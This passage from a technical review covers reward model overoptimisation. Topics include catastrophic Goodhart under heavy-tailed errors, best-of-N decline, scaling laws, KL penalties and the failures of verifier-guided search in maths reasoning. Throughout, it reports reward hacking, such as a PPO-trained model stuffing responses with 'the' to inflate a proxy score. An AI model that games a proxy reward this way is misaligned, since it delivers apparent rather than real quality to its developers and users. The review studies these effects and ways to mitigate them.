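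Kwa and colleagues give another example of how dependence can spoil a good result. They prove that if errors are independent and have sufficiently light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then accepting only responses above an ever higher score makes the average true reward grow without limit. Now let the true reward follow a standard normal distribution, and let the reward model make normal errors when the true reward is between −1 and 1 and no errors otherwise. The errors average zero at every level of quality. But a response with a true reward of 4 scores only 4, while mediocre responses with lucky errors fill all the highest scores. The average true reward then never gets far. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0. It should be 1, because among the mediocre responses the better ones still need smaller errors.)

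*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) also drops the assumption of independence. They report that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when the goal and the error are both light-tailed, but that a heavy-tailed error can produce overoptimisation. The light-tailed result can't mean that light tails always make heavy selection safe, because heavy selection is unsafe in both examples above, where all the tails are light.

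### Catastrophic Goodhart

Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" for cases where a policy gets an arbitrarily high proxy reward but no more true reward than the base model. Their main theorem is that if the proxy rewards of the base model's responses are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. Developers often limit this divergence in the hope of keeping a language model where its reward model is reliable.

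The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a constant c and a high threshold t. Raise the total probability of all responses that score above t to c/t, keeping their relative proportions, and scale down the rest to make room. These responses all score at least t, so they add at least about (c/t) × t = c to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) × ln(1 / P(score > t))

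With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the penalty goes to zero as t increases, while the gain stays at c. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, and the penalty approaches a fixed amount. With a normal tail, the logarithm grows like t², so the penalty keeps growing.

The table shows this calculation for proxy rewards that follow Student's t with three degrees of freedom, with c = 10 and true rewards between 0 and 1. Under this distribution, responses above a high threshold t score 1.5t on average, so the gain is 15 rather than 10.

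| Threshold t | Base probability of a score above t | New probability | KL divergence | Gain in average proxy reward | Largest possible change in average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10^−9 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 15 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 × 10^−12 | 0.1% | 0.020 nats | 15 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 1.1 × 10^−15 | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats | 15 | 0.0001 |

In the last row, the policy behaves exactly like the base model 99.99% of the time, but its average proxy reward is 15 points higher. If proxy rewards followed a standard normal distribution, the same gain would require a KL divergence of at least 112.5 nats.

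The true reward doesn't need to be bounded for this. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average can't move far when the KL divergence is small. None of this requires the errors to be independent of quality.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a KL penalty is more likely to push both the proxy reward and the KL divergence very high, which might bring real improvements too. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed value, since the policy might gain more proxy reward by making a few errors more extreme than by improving ordinary responses. Bounding the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but it can remove important information. In their example, a stock-trading program should account for rare, huge losses.

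Best-of-N can't concentrate on rare responses so easily, because it makes a response at most N times as likely as under the base model. Reaching the last row of the table would take about 90 billion samples. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that if the tail falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ, the average proxy reward of best-of-N grows at most in proportion to (ln N)^(1/θ). It concludes that best-of-N avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart in such cases. This condition covers some heavy tails but not power laws like Student's t. Even when it holds, the true reward can still fall back to the base average.

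Kwa and colleagues deliberately added heavy-tailed errors in simulations of best-of-N with up to 65,536 samples. In most cases, the true reward had twice the standard deviation of the error, so the proxy was fairly accurate overall. With normal errors, the true reward kept rising as the number of samples grew. With Student's t or lognormal errors, it peaked at roughly 100 to 1,000 samples and then began to decline in five of six combinations. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite average, selection never helped noticeably.

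Kwa and colleagues also trained Pythia 1B with PPO. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward and created the proxy reward by adding a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The program adjusted the KL penalty to target a divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the responses were still reasonable text with more "the" than usual. Later responses contained an enormous number of them, and the proxy reward passed one billion. Kwa and colleagues note that this result depends on the settings, and that capping the reward would have prevented it.

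### Measuring the tails of real reward models

Whether catastrophic Goodhart is a practical danger depends on the tails of the reward models people use. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat.

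They then compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which estimates how heavy a distribution's tail is from the largest values in a sample. The small model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. But random tokens are a much less realistic base model than Llama.

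Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the experiments also included an automated search for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary Llama responses. Llama's probability of producing that sequence is roughly e^−1340. A policy that returned it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of proxy reward. Catastrophic Goodhart would require a far higher score or a far more probable sequence.

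This is good evidence that these two reward models don't have the very heavy tails that the theorem requires, but it's not conclusive. A sample of 16,000 texts would most likely miss a kind of response with a probability of one in a million, and the automated search covered only a tiny part of the response space. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed, because heavy tails in the error and the true reward could cancel out. Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely.

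Earlier experiments with small reward models found overoptimisation, even though more optimisation should keep helping if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, for example because responses with large errors tend to have features that people dislike. Testing this requires knowing which responses are actually good.

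### The contest between correct and incorrect answers

Yano and colleagues study this dependence on problems whose answers a program can check. Best-of-N is right when the highest-scoring correct response outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. They used a public collection of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 responses per pair. The problems come from MATH, GSM8K, MiniF2F (formal proofs) and CodeContests (programming). They scored the responses with six reward models that rank highly on RewardBench 2.

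If both groups of scores are normally distributed, their averages determine whether a second sample helps. Their spreads determine what happens when N is very large, unless the spreads are equal, in which case the averages determine that too. This gives simple conditions for the four patterns of best-of-N accuracy, and the last column shows how many of the pairs met each one.

| Higher average score | Wider spread of scores | Accuracy as N grows | Share of pairs |
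|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Keeps rising | 18.1% |
| Correct | Incorrect | Rises, then falls | 70.8% |
| Incorrect | Correct | Falls, then rises | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | Keeps falling | 9.7% |

By this measure, most pairs are at risk of eventual decline. The variances that Yano and colleagues report for three combinations of problems and language model show the same pattern. Correct responses had the higher average score in all 18 cases.

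| Reward model | GSM8K, Llama-3-8B: correct / incorrect | MATH, Llama-3-8B: correct / incorrect | MATH, Pythia-12B: correct / incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMO-Llama3.1-8B | 0.49 / 1.4 | 2.0 / 4.3 | 3.7 / 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-RM-RB2 | 0.37 / 1.3 | 0.87 / 1.8 | 2.3 / 2.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 22 / 28 | 53 / 74 | 42 / 48 |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | 1.9 / 5.3 | 3.7 / 8.1 | 9.6 / 11 |
| Skywork-Qwen-4B | 1.9 / 6.3 | 35 / 22 | 17 / 15 |
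| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 2.2 / 7.5 | 7.1 / 12 | 19 / 20 |

Incorrect responses had the larger variance in 16 of the 18 cases. The two exceptions were Skywork-Qwen-4B on both sets of MATH answers. One plausible reason is that a response can be wrong in many more ways than it can be right. Incorrect responses range from obvious nonsense to near misses, so a reward model gives them a wide range of scores.

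### How soon the incorrect answers win

The highest of n values from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). Yano and colleagues set this estimate for correct responses equal to the one for incorrect responses. Solving for n gives the turnover point:

n* = exp( (difference of means)² / (2 × (difference of standard deviations)²) )

If the means differ by 1, n* is about 23 when the standard deviations differ by 0.4 and about 2,980 when they differ by 0.25. When they differ by 0.1, n* is about 5 × 10^21, which is too many samples to draw in practice. A small error in measuring the standard deviations can therefore change n* by orders of magnitude.

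Yano and colleagues describe n* as the scale at which incorrect responses catch up, rather than the best N. The two were close in their simulations, but they can be far apart. If correct and incorrect responses are equally common, correct ones score 1 higher on average, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct and 1.4 for incorrect, then best-of-N accuracy, calculated directly, peaks at 67% when N is 7, although n* is 23. By N = 1,000 it is below 40%. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, accuracy peaks at 74% when N is about 30 and drops to about 63% by the n* of 2,980. Setting N to n* would draw too many samples in both cases.

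The formula also shows why a larger variance for incorrect responses isn't always a practical problem. The reported averages and variances for RAMO on GSM8K give an n* of about 22. For Skywork-Qwen-8B on the answers from Pythia-12B, the variances are 19 and 20 and correct responses score 4.4 points higher on average, so n* has hundreds of digits.

Normal distributions are also only a rough description of the scores. Yano and colleagues tested how well various distributions fit the scores of Pythia-12B's answers to each MATH problem. For Skywork-Qwen-8B's scores, a normal distribution passed the test on 41% of problems for correct responses and only 9% for incorrect ones. Student's t passed on 42% and 9%, and a skewed normal distribution on 56% and 41%. So the scores seem to depart from normal mainly by being lopsided, not by having heavier tails on both sides. A lopsided distribution can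 have a longer or shorter upper tail than its standard deviation suggests, which makes n* even less reliable.

### Light tails and wide spreads

The results of Yano and colleagues are compatible with the light tails that Kwa and colleagues found, because the two groups measured different things. Kwa and colleagues measured how quickly high scores become rare among all responses, without checking which responses were good. Yano and colleagues compared the scores of correct and incorrect responses to the same problem. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 1.4, all the scores are light-tailed and a plot of them would show no sign of trouble, yet best-of-N still gets worse after seven samples.

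The two measurements also concern different risks. Light tails make it unlikely that a policy could gain a huge proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, but the highest-scoring responses may still be bad. For best-of-N, the tail of the scores alone doesn't determine whether those responses are good, because compressing all scores into the range from 0 to 1 while preserving their order would remove any heavy tail without changing which response is selected. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) adapts its search to the tail of each prompt's scores, but tails of the same shape can consist mostly of correct responses on one prompt and mostly of incorrect ones on another.

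The comparison of correct and incorrect responses is more relevant to deciding how far to search, though it covers only problems with checkable answers. It also suggests less danger in practice than the 70.8% figure does, because that figure concerns what would happen with unlimited samples. Yano and colleagues report average accuracy over all pairs for four of their reward models, and it increased for all four as N rose from 32 to 8,192. For example, it rose from 33.5% to 39.5% with Skywork-Qwen-8B and from 31.5% to 34.3% with Llama-3.1-8B-RM-RB2.

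These averages combine problems where search helps with problems where it does harm. Among the pairs that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, accuracy with Skywork-Qwen-8B fell from 15.7% to 4.9% over the same range. Part of that fall is a selection effect if they chose these pairs because accuracy on them declined. Even so, a large search can steadily improve a reward model's average result while making its choices on some problems almost always wrong.

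## How much optimisation a reward model can bear

Choosing N for a search, or β for training, requires some idea of where the average true reward will peak. Since 2022, researchers have looked for general rules that predict the peak from the size of the reward model and the amount of preference data it was trained on. They usually measure optimisation by the KL divergence from the base model, which lets them compare best-of-N and reinforcement learning on the same scale.

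### Best-of-N in nats

The KL divergence of best-of-N follows from the winner's score quantile u, which has density N u^(N−1), compared with 1 for an ordinary base-model response. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over winners gives ln N + (N − 1) × (average of ln u), and the average of ln u is −1/N. So

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

This is 2.7 nats at N = 40 and 5.9 nats at N = 1,000. For large N it is close to ln N − 1, so ten times as many samples add only about 2.3 nats.

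*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. It is nearly exact when the N samples rarely include the same response twice, which is normal for long texts. But if a model has only two possible outputs, both equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is.

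Tied scores, like those in the maths example, also lower the true divergence:

| N | Formula | Actual KL divergence in the maths example |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 nats | 1.4 nats |
| 40 | 2.7 nats | 2.2 nats |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 4.6 nats |
| 10,000 | 8.2 nats | 6.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 nats | 6.9 nats |

The actual divergence stops at 6.9 nats because by then best-of-N practically always returns a polished but wrong response, and more samples change nothing.

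### What KL divergence leaves out

Two policies with the same KL divergence can differ greatly in quality. In the maths example, returning only good responses takes 2.3 nats and gives an average true reward of 0.9. Returning a polished but wrong response 43% of the time, and otherwise sampling as usual, also takes 2.3 nats but gives only 0.30. A policy can also move far from its starting point and still perform well, as a language model did in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) when it was trained with no KL penalty against a reward model designed to give cautious scores.

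KL divergence can also be small when a few responses have become enormously more probable. Rényi divergence of order 2, which is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient, is more sensitive to such increases. According to a bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), it is at most 6.2 nats for best-of-1,000, close to the KL divergence of 5.9 nats. But it is about 16 nats for the policy from the discussion of heavy tails, which gained 15 points of proxy reward at a KL divergence of 0.0024 nats. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) notes that penalties on chi-squared divergence, which is the coverage coefficient minus one, can give guarantees that KL penalties cannot.

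### The scaling laws of 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gave the first careful measurements of overoptimisation. Instead of human judges, a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 model against each proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold model's scores for its responses.

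Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold reward over the base model was close to

Best-of-N: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using searches of up to 1,000 samples, then found that it also predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold at the very start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

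In the best-of-N formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). The gain falls to zero at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. If β were 0.15 instead, it would be at 11.1 nats, or about 180,000 samples. A modest error in β can therefore make a prediction of the best N useless, even if the predicted KL divergence is roughly right.

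Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in α mainly to ordinary noise in the scores, and β mainly to the reward model's failures on unfamiliar responses. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and the constants changed smoothly with reward model size, although for reinforcement learning a single α fitted reward models of every size. The language model's size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion parameters, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

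More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced the later decline, but the researchers found no clean formula for this. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of all sizes were barely better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data made little difference. The loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 different comparisons.

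In the same experiment, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods' curves looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) reports the same rise and fall in language models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

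Larger reward models have also helped in newer work. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as the reward models. For a 4-billion-parameter writer, replacing a 4-billion-parameter judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak gold Elo rating, which is based on pairwise contests, from 1,488 to 1,719. These judges gave verdicts without reasoning first. Among judges that reasoned first, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

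However, a gold model can only reveal errors it doesn't share with the proxy. With a writer and a judge of 4 billion parameters each, 94% of the stories at the peak gold rating began with the same line, so few readers would consider that output the writer's best.

### Whether a KL penalty helps

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty allowed a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but not a measurably higher gold reward. The penalty affected the gold reward in a similar way to stopping training early. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings, and later results suggest that it does.

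Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on general instructions. Its responses beat the reference responses 44.2% of the time without a penalty and 52.8% with one. Both figures include early stopping, so the penalty must have helped in a way that early stopping did not.

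The benefit of a penalty depended on how easy the reward was to exploit. On GSM8K, with a small language model as judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 1.9% of questions correctly after training without a penalty and 55.5% after training with one. When the reward came from a rule-based check of the answers instead, a penalty lowered the accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter model from 52.1% to 44.2%.

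Ackermann and colleagues also tried resetting the reference model to the latest version during training. On a summarisation task, this gave a higher gold reward than any fixed penalty they tested. If each round between resets were fully optimised, resetting would only have the same effect as a weaker penalty, so the advantage must come from how training proceeds. But no penalty corrects the reward model's scores. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge and says that some large training runs now succeed without one.

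### A limit set by the number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), took up the question about data that the 2022 experiments had left open. In their model, every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. Someone compares M pairs of responses, chosen without knowing the rewards, and a policy then uses the results to pick a response while staying within K nats of the base model. Its average gain in true reward is at most

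σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The term with K comes from the KL budget. A general inequality limits how much an average can change when a distribution moves by K nats. For normal rewards, it says that for every positive t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Best-of-N with perfect scores comes close to this limit. For N = 1,000, K is about 5.9 nats, so the limit is 3.44σ, and the best of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24σ above the mean.

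The term with M comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Because the rewards are independent, the comparisons provide no information about any other response, so choosing a response outside the comparisons gains nothing on average. The policy can do no better than pick the best of the compared responses that suit the prompt. There are about 2pM of these, and the best of n normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln n) above the mean. A slightly more careful version of this argument gives the term ln(1 + 2pM).

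The researchers also prove that comparing every pair within a group of about √(2M) responses achieves a gain of the same order as the upper limit. When M and K are large, this gain is at most a factor of √2 below the limit.

The table shows what the upper limit implies if p is 0.01, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Comparisons M | KL budget at which data become the limit | Matching N in best-of-N | Largest possible gain |
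|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.1 nats | 160 | 2.9σ |
| 30,000 | 6.4 nats | 1,600 | 3.6σ |
| 300,000 | 8.7 nats | 16,000 | 4.2σ |
| 3,000,000 | 11.0 nats | 160,000 | 4.7σ |

Ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation, which in best-of-N means ten times as many samples. Increasing the comparisons from 300,000 to 3 million and the samples per prompt from 16,000 to 160,000 raises the largest possible gain by only about 12%.

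Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a related conclusion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* by counting bits of information about the true reward. Under their conditions, if a proxy is built from too little information, a highly capable agent that fully optimises it does worse than an uninformed policy, while a suitably limited agent does well.

### Testing the law with a 70B gold model

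To test the predicted growth with M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A small language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from real users, giving 300 pairs per prompt. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts. They then ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gain in gold reward for each proxy.

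For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(ln M) fitted peak gain with an R² of 0.992. The R² was 0.990 for a curve in ln M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The data therefore rule out fast growth but barely separate √(ln M) from ln M. With noisy labels, ln M fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.954 against 0.951. For the two larger proxies, the data favoured √(ln M) when the labels were noise-free.

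The two forms are hard to tell apart because √(ln M) is almost a straight line in ln M over this range. If the two curves meet at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. The choice between them therefore matters little in practice. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would add about 30% of the rise seen so far under the √(ln M) form and 37% under the linear form.

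The experiment tested the height of the peak but not its location, so the advice to let the KL budget grow with ln M is still a theoretical prediction. The theory also doesn't predict the downturn that can occur with real proxies. Its limit levels off once the data run out, and a proxy that made the best possible use of the comparisons would level off too.

### Are rewards normal and independent?

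The normal distribution is a rough approximation. Aouad and colleagues plotted 8,192 gold scores for each of four prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail on the low side. For other reward models, *BEACON* (2025) reports roughly normal scores for many prompts, with occasional exceptions caused by a few very low scores. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) finds two overlapping normal groups, perhaps because training on comparisons pushes the scores of preferred and rejected responses apart.

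These departures have little effect on the upper limit. The proof works for any true reward whose high values are no more common than under a normal distribution, and for any bounded reward if σ is replaced by half the reward's range. But the gain may then be well below the limit. For example, when answers are either right or wrong, the gain stops growing once every returned answer is right.

Independence is much harder to defend. Aouad and colleagues measured every gain on prompts that weren't in the training data, where a reward model would be useless if comparisons revealed nothing about other responses. Reward models work because similar responses tend to have similar rewards. The theory makes more sense if its "responses" are kinds of response that recur across prompts, with p as a measure of how often they do. But nobody has measured p, so the theory is better at explaining the shape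 of the curve than at predicting how many comparisons a particular search needs.

The theory also assumes that people choose the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards. Developers can instead collect new comparisons on the responses that optimisation has started to favour, and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that if training covered the same total d in k equal steps, with a fresh reward model for each, the final gold reward would rise by βd ln k. This assumes that α and β stay the same between steps, which they didn't test.

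## Searches that go beyond independent samples

Best-of-N scores only finished responses, and no sample influences another. Some searches instead score unfinished responses and continue only the promising ones, while others repeatedly rewrite parts of a response. These searches can find good responses that independent sampling would rarely produce, but they rely more heavily on the reward model because each score affects what the language model writes next.

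### Beam search and tree search

These searches need a model that can score partial solutions. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually by estimating whether the step is correct. An outcome value model estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct final answer. Engineers call both verifiers, although neither can prove that a step or an answer is correct.

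Beam search works in rounds. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, use this version:

1. The language model writes K possible first steps.
2. The verifier scores them, and the program keeps the b highest-scoring ones and deletes the rest.
3. The language model writes K/b possible next steps for each survivor, which gives K partial solutions again.
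4. The program repeats the scoring and writing until all b survivors are complete.

With b = 1, this is greedy search.

Tree searches don't have to commit so early. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) test two kinds in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*. Greedy best-first search keeps a list of all unexplored partial solutions and always continues the one with the highest score, even if that means going back to an earlier step. Monte Carlo tree search chooses a branch based on both its average score and how little the search has explored it. The language model then adds a step and finishes the solution from there. The search scores the finished solution and updates the average for every step that led to it.

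Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the language model gets each step right 80% of the time, and a wrong step can't be repaired later. A single attempt succeeds 10.7% of the time (0.8^10), and at least one of eight attempts succeeds 60% of the time. Greedy search with eight candidates per step generates about as much text as eight attempts. With a perfect verifier, it would almost always succeed, because the chance that all eight candidates for a step are wrong is about 1 in 390,000.

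Now suppose the verifier picks a correct step 95% of the time. The search then succeeds 0.95^10, or 60%, of the time, which is no more often than at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds. With four times the budget, at least one of 32 independent attempts succeeds 97% of the time, but the search stays at 60% unless the verifier becomes more accurate. Discarding a partial solution also removes all its continuations, and later scores can't recover them.

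### Guided search against repeated sampling

Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. They compared beam search with repeated sampling, using Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B to solve problems from GSM8K and MATH. A method succeeded on a problem if at least one of its finished solutions was correct.

On GSM8K with a process reward model, beam search was more than 20 percentage points ahead of repeated sampling when each method produced one finished solution. It had fallen behind by 16 solutions and was about 5 points behind at 32. On MATH with an outcome value model, repeated sampling overtook beam search at four solutions and was about 20 points ahead at 32.

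The table shows beam search's lead over repeated sampling, in percentage points, with DeepSeekMath on MATH. In the last two rows, the training data contained no problems of the level tested.

| Difficulty | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
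| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, not in training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The comparison favors beam search, which generated eight candidates at every step for each solution it finished and so produced roughly eight times as much text. The extra computation may explain part of its early lead, but beam search still lost at 32 solutions.

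To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates per round, with the value model as the verifier. They counted a partial solution as viable if the language model reached the correct answer in any of several attempts to finish it. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, there was a round in which the language model had produced viable candidates but the verifier kept none of them. This happened most often when few of the candidates were viable. In a separate test of the first round, increasing the number of candidates to as many as 256 raised the number of problems with at least one viable candidate, but the verifier became little better at keeping one, and sometimes worse.

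Lack of variety probably contributed too. Several of the partial solutions that beam search keeps can share the same early steps, so 32 solutions from one search tend to be more alike than 32 independent ones. A more varied set is more likely to include at least one correct solution, which is all the test requires.

Cinquin and colleagues instead graded a single final answer. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with a process reward model from the same family on 23 sets of maths problems. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7% accuracy, beam search 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%, and these differences were not statistically significant. Greedy best-first search reached only 46.0%. At least one of eight independent solutions was correct 79.8% of the time, so better selection could have raised accuracy. The tree searches generated considerably more text than best-of-8 but were no more accurate.

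One reason is that the process reward model was less accurate on unfinished solutions. The correlation between its scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier.

Wider searches can still help when the scores are good enough. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026), increasing the beam width from one to four with a process reward model raised accuracy from 42.3% to 51.2% for Mistral, from 59.2% to 65.4% for Llama and from 71.7% to 75.1% for Qwen. When the search scored partial solutions by how predictable they were to the language model, the same change lowered accuracy by 3.9 points for Mistral and 5.4 for Llama, and made no difference for Qwen.

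### Why dead ends get the highest scores

Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyse these failures mathematically in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. They call a partial solution viable if some continuation reaches the correct answer; otherwise it is a dead end. Greedy search fails as soon as one dead end scores higher than every viable candidate, and the more dead ends there are, the more likely it is that one of them scores that high by chance.

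For example, suppose the verifier's errors are normally distributed and the one viable candidate is truly better than each dead end by two standard deviations of the error. The viable candidate gets the highest score 71% of the time among eight candidates, but only 38% of the time among 64. If the number of viable candidates also rose from one to eight, selection would become more reliable. Adding candidates is therefore riskiest on hard problems, where nearly all of the extra ones are dead ends.

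Keeping more candidates helps because several errors must then occur together before the search loses every viable one. Joo and Klabjan also propose keeping partial solutions that both score highly and differ from each other. This improved guided search by 17% to 35% on average and did better than the other methods in 14 of 16 settings.

Yu and colleagues chose which partial solutions to keep at random, with better odds for higher scores. The share of rounds that kept a viable candidate rose by about 2 percentage points on GSM8K and by up to 12 on MATH problems from a difficulty level left out of training. They also tried finishing each partial solution once and scoring the result with the same verifier. This worked best when they ignored the partial solution's own score, which is further evidence that verifiers score finished solutions more accurately than partial ones.

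### False positives in process reward models

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that process reward models score wrong steps too highly. In PRM800K, a common training dataset, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of full solutions are, because one wrong step makes a whole solution wrong. A model trained to label each step separately can therefore do well by approving most of them.

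Cinquin and colleagues used a process reward model that approved 95% of correct steps on PRMBench, a benchmark of individual steps, but also 69% of incorrect ones. GenPRM-7B, a generative process reward model, did not have this bias toward approval. It approved only 26% of incorrect steps, but also only 52% of correct ones.

To show what false positives do to best-of-N, Agrawal and colleagues consider a verifier that simply approves or rejects each finished response. Let p be the share of responses that are correct, f the share of incorrect responses that the verifier approves, and m the share of correct responses that it rejects. It then approves a random response with probability

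q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Best-of-N picks at random from the approved responses, or from all N if the verifier approves none. Its accuracy is

(1 − (1 − q)^N) × p(1 − m)/q + (1 − q)^N × pm/(1 − q)

The first part covers searches with at least one approved response. In it, p(1 − m)/q is the share of approved responses that are correct. As N grows, the second part shrinks toward zero and accuracy approaches this share. The table shows the results if 20% of the base model's responses are correct.

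| False positives (f) | Wrong rejections (m) | Accuracy at N = 4 | Accuracy at N = 16 | Limit for large N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 50.8% | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 54.0% | 81.4% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 0% | 52.2% | 71.1% | 71.4% |
| 10% | 50% | 36.0% | 53.7% | 55.6% |
| 0% | 50% | 41.7% | 83.5% | 100% |

Halving the false positive rate in the first row raises the limit by 12 points, while eliminating all wrong rejections raises it by only one. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false positives cap accuracy, while wrong rejections only slow the search.

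The proof that wrong rejections do no lasting harm assumes there are no false positives. If there are some, rejecting more correct responses also lowers the limit on accuracy, because wrong responses then make up a larger share of those approved. In beam search, a wrong rejection can also remove the last viable partial solution.

The formula treats all approved responses as equally good, so it never predicts a decline from a larger search as long as the verifier approves correct responses more often than incorrect ones. With finer scores, a larger search can do worse, as it did in the maths example. The 69% from PRMBench also can't be used as f, because it applies to single steps, while f applies to whole responses.

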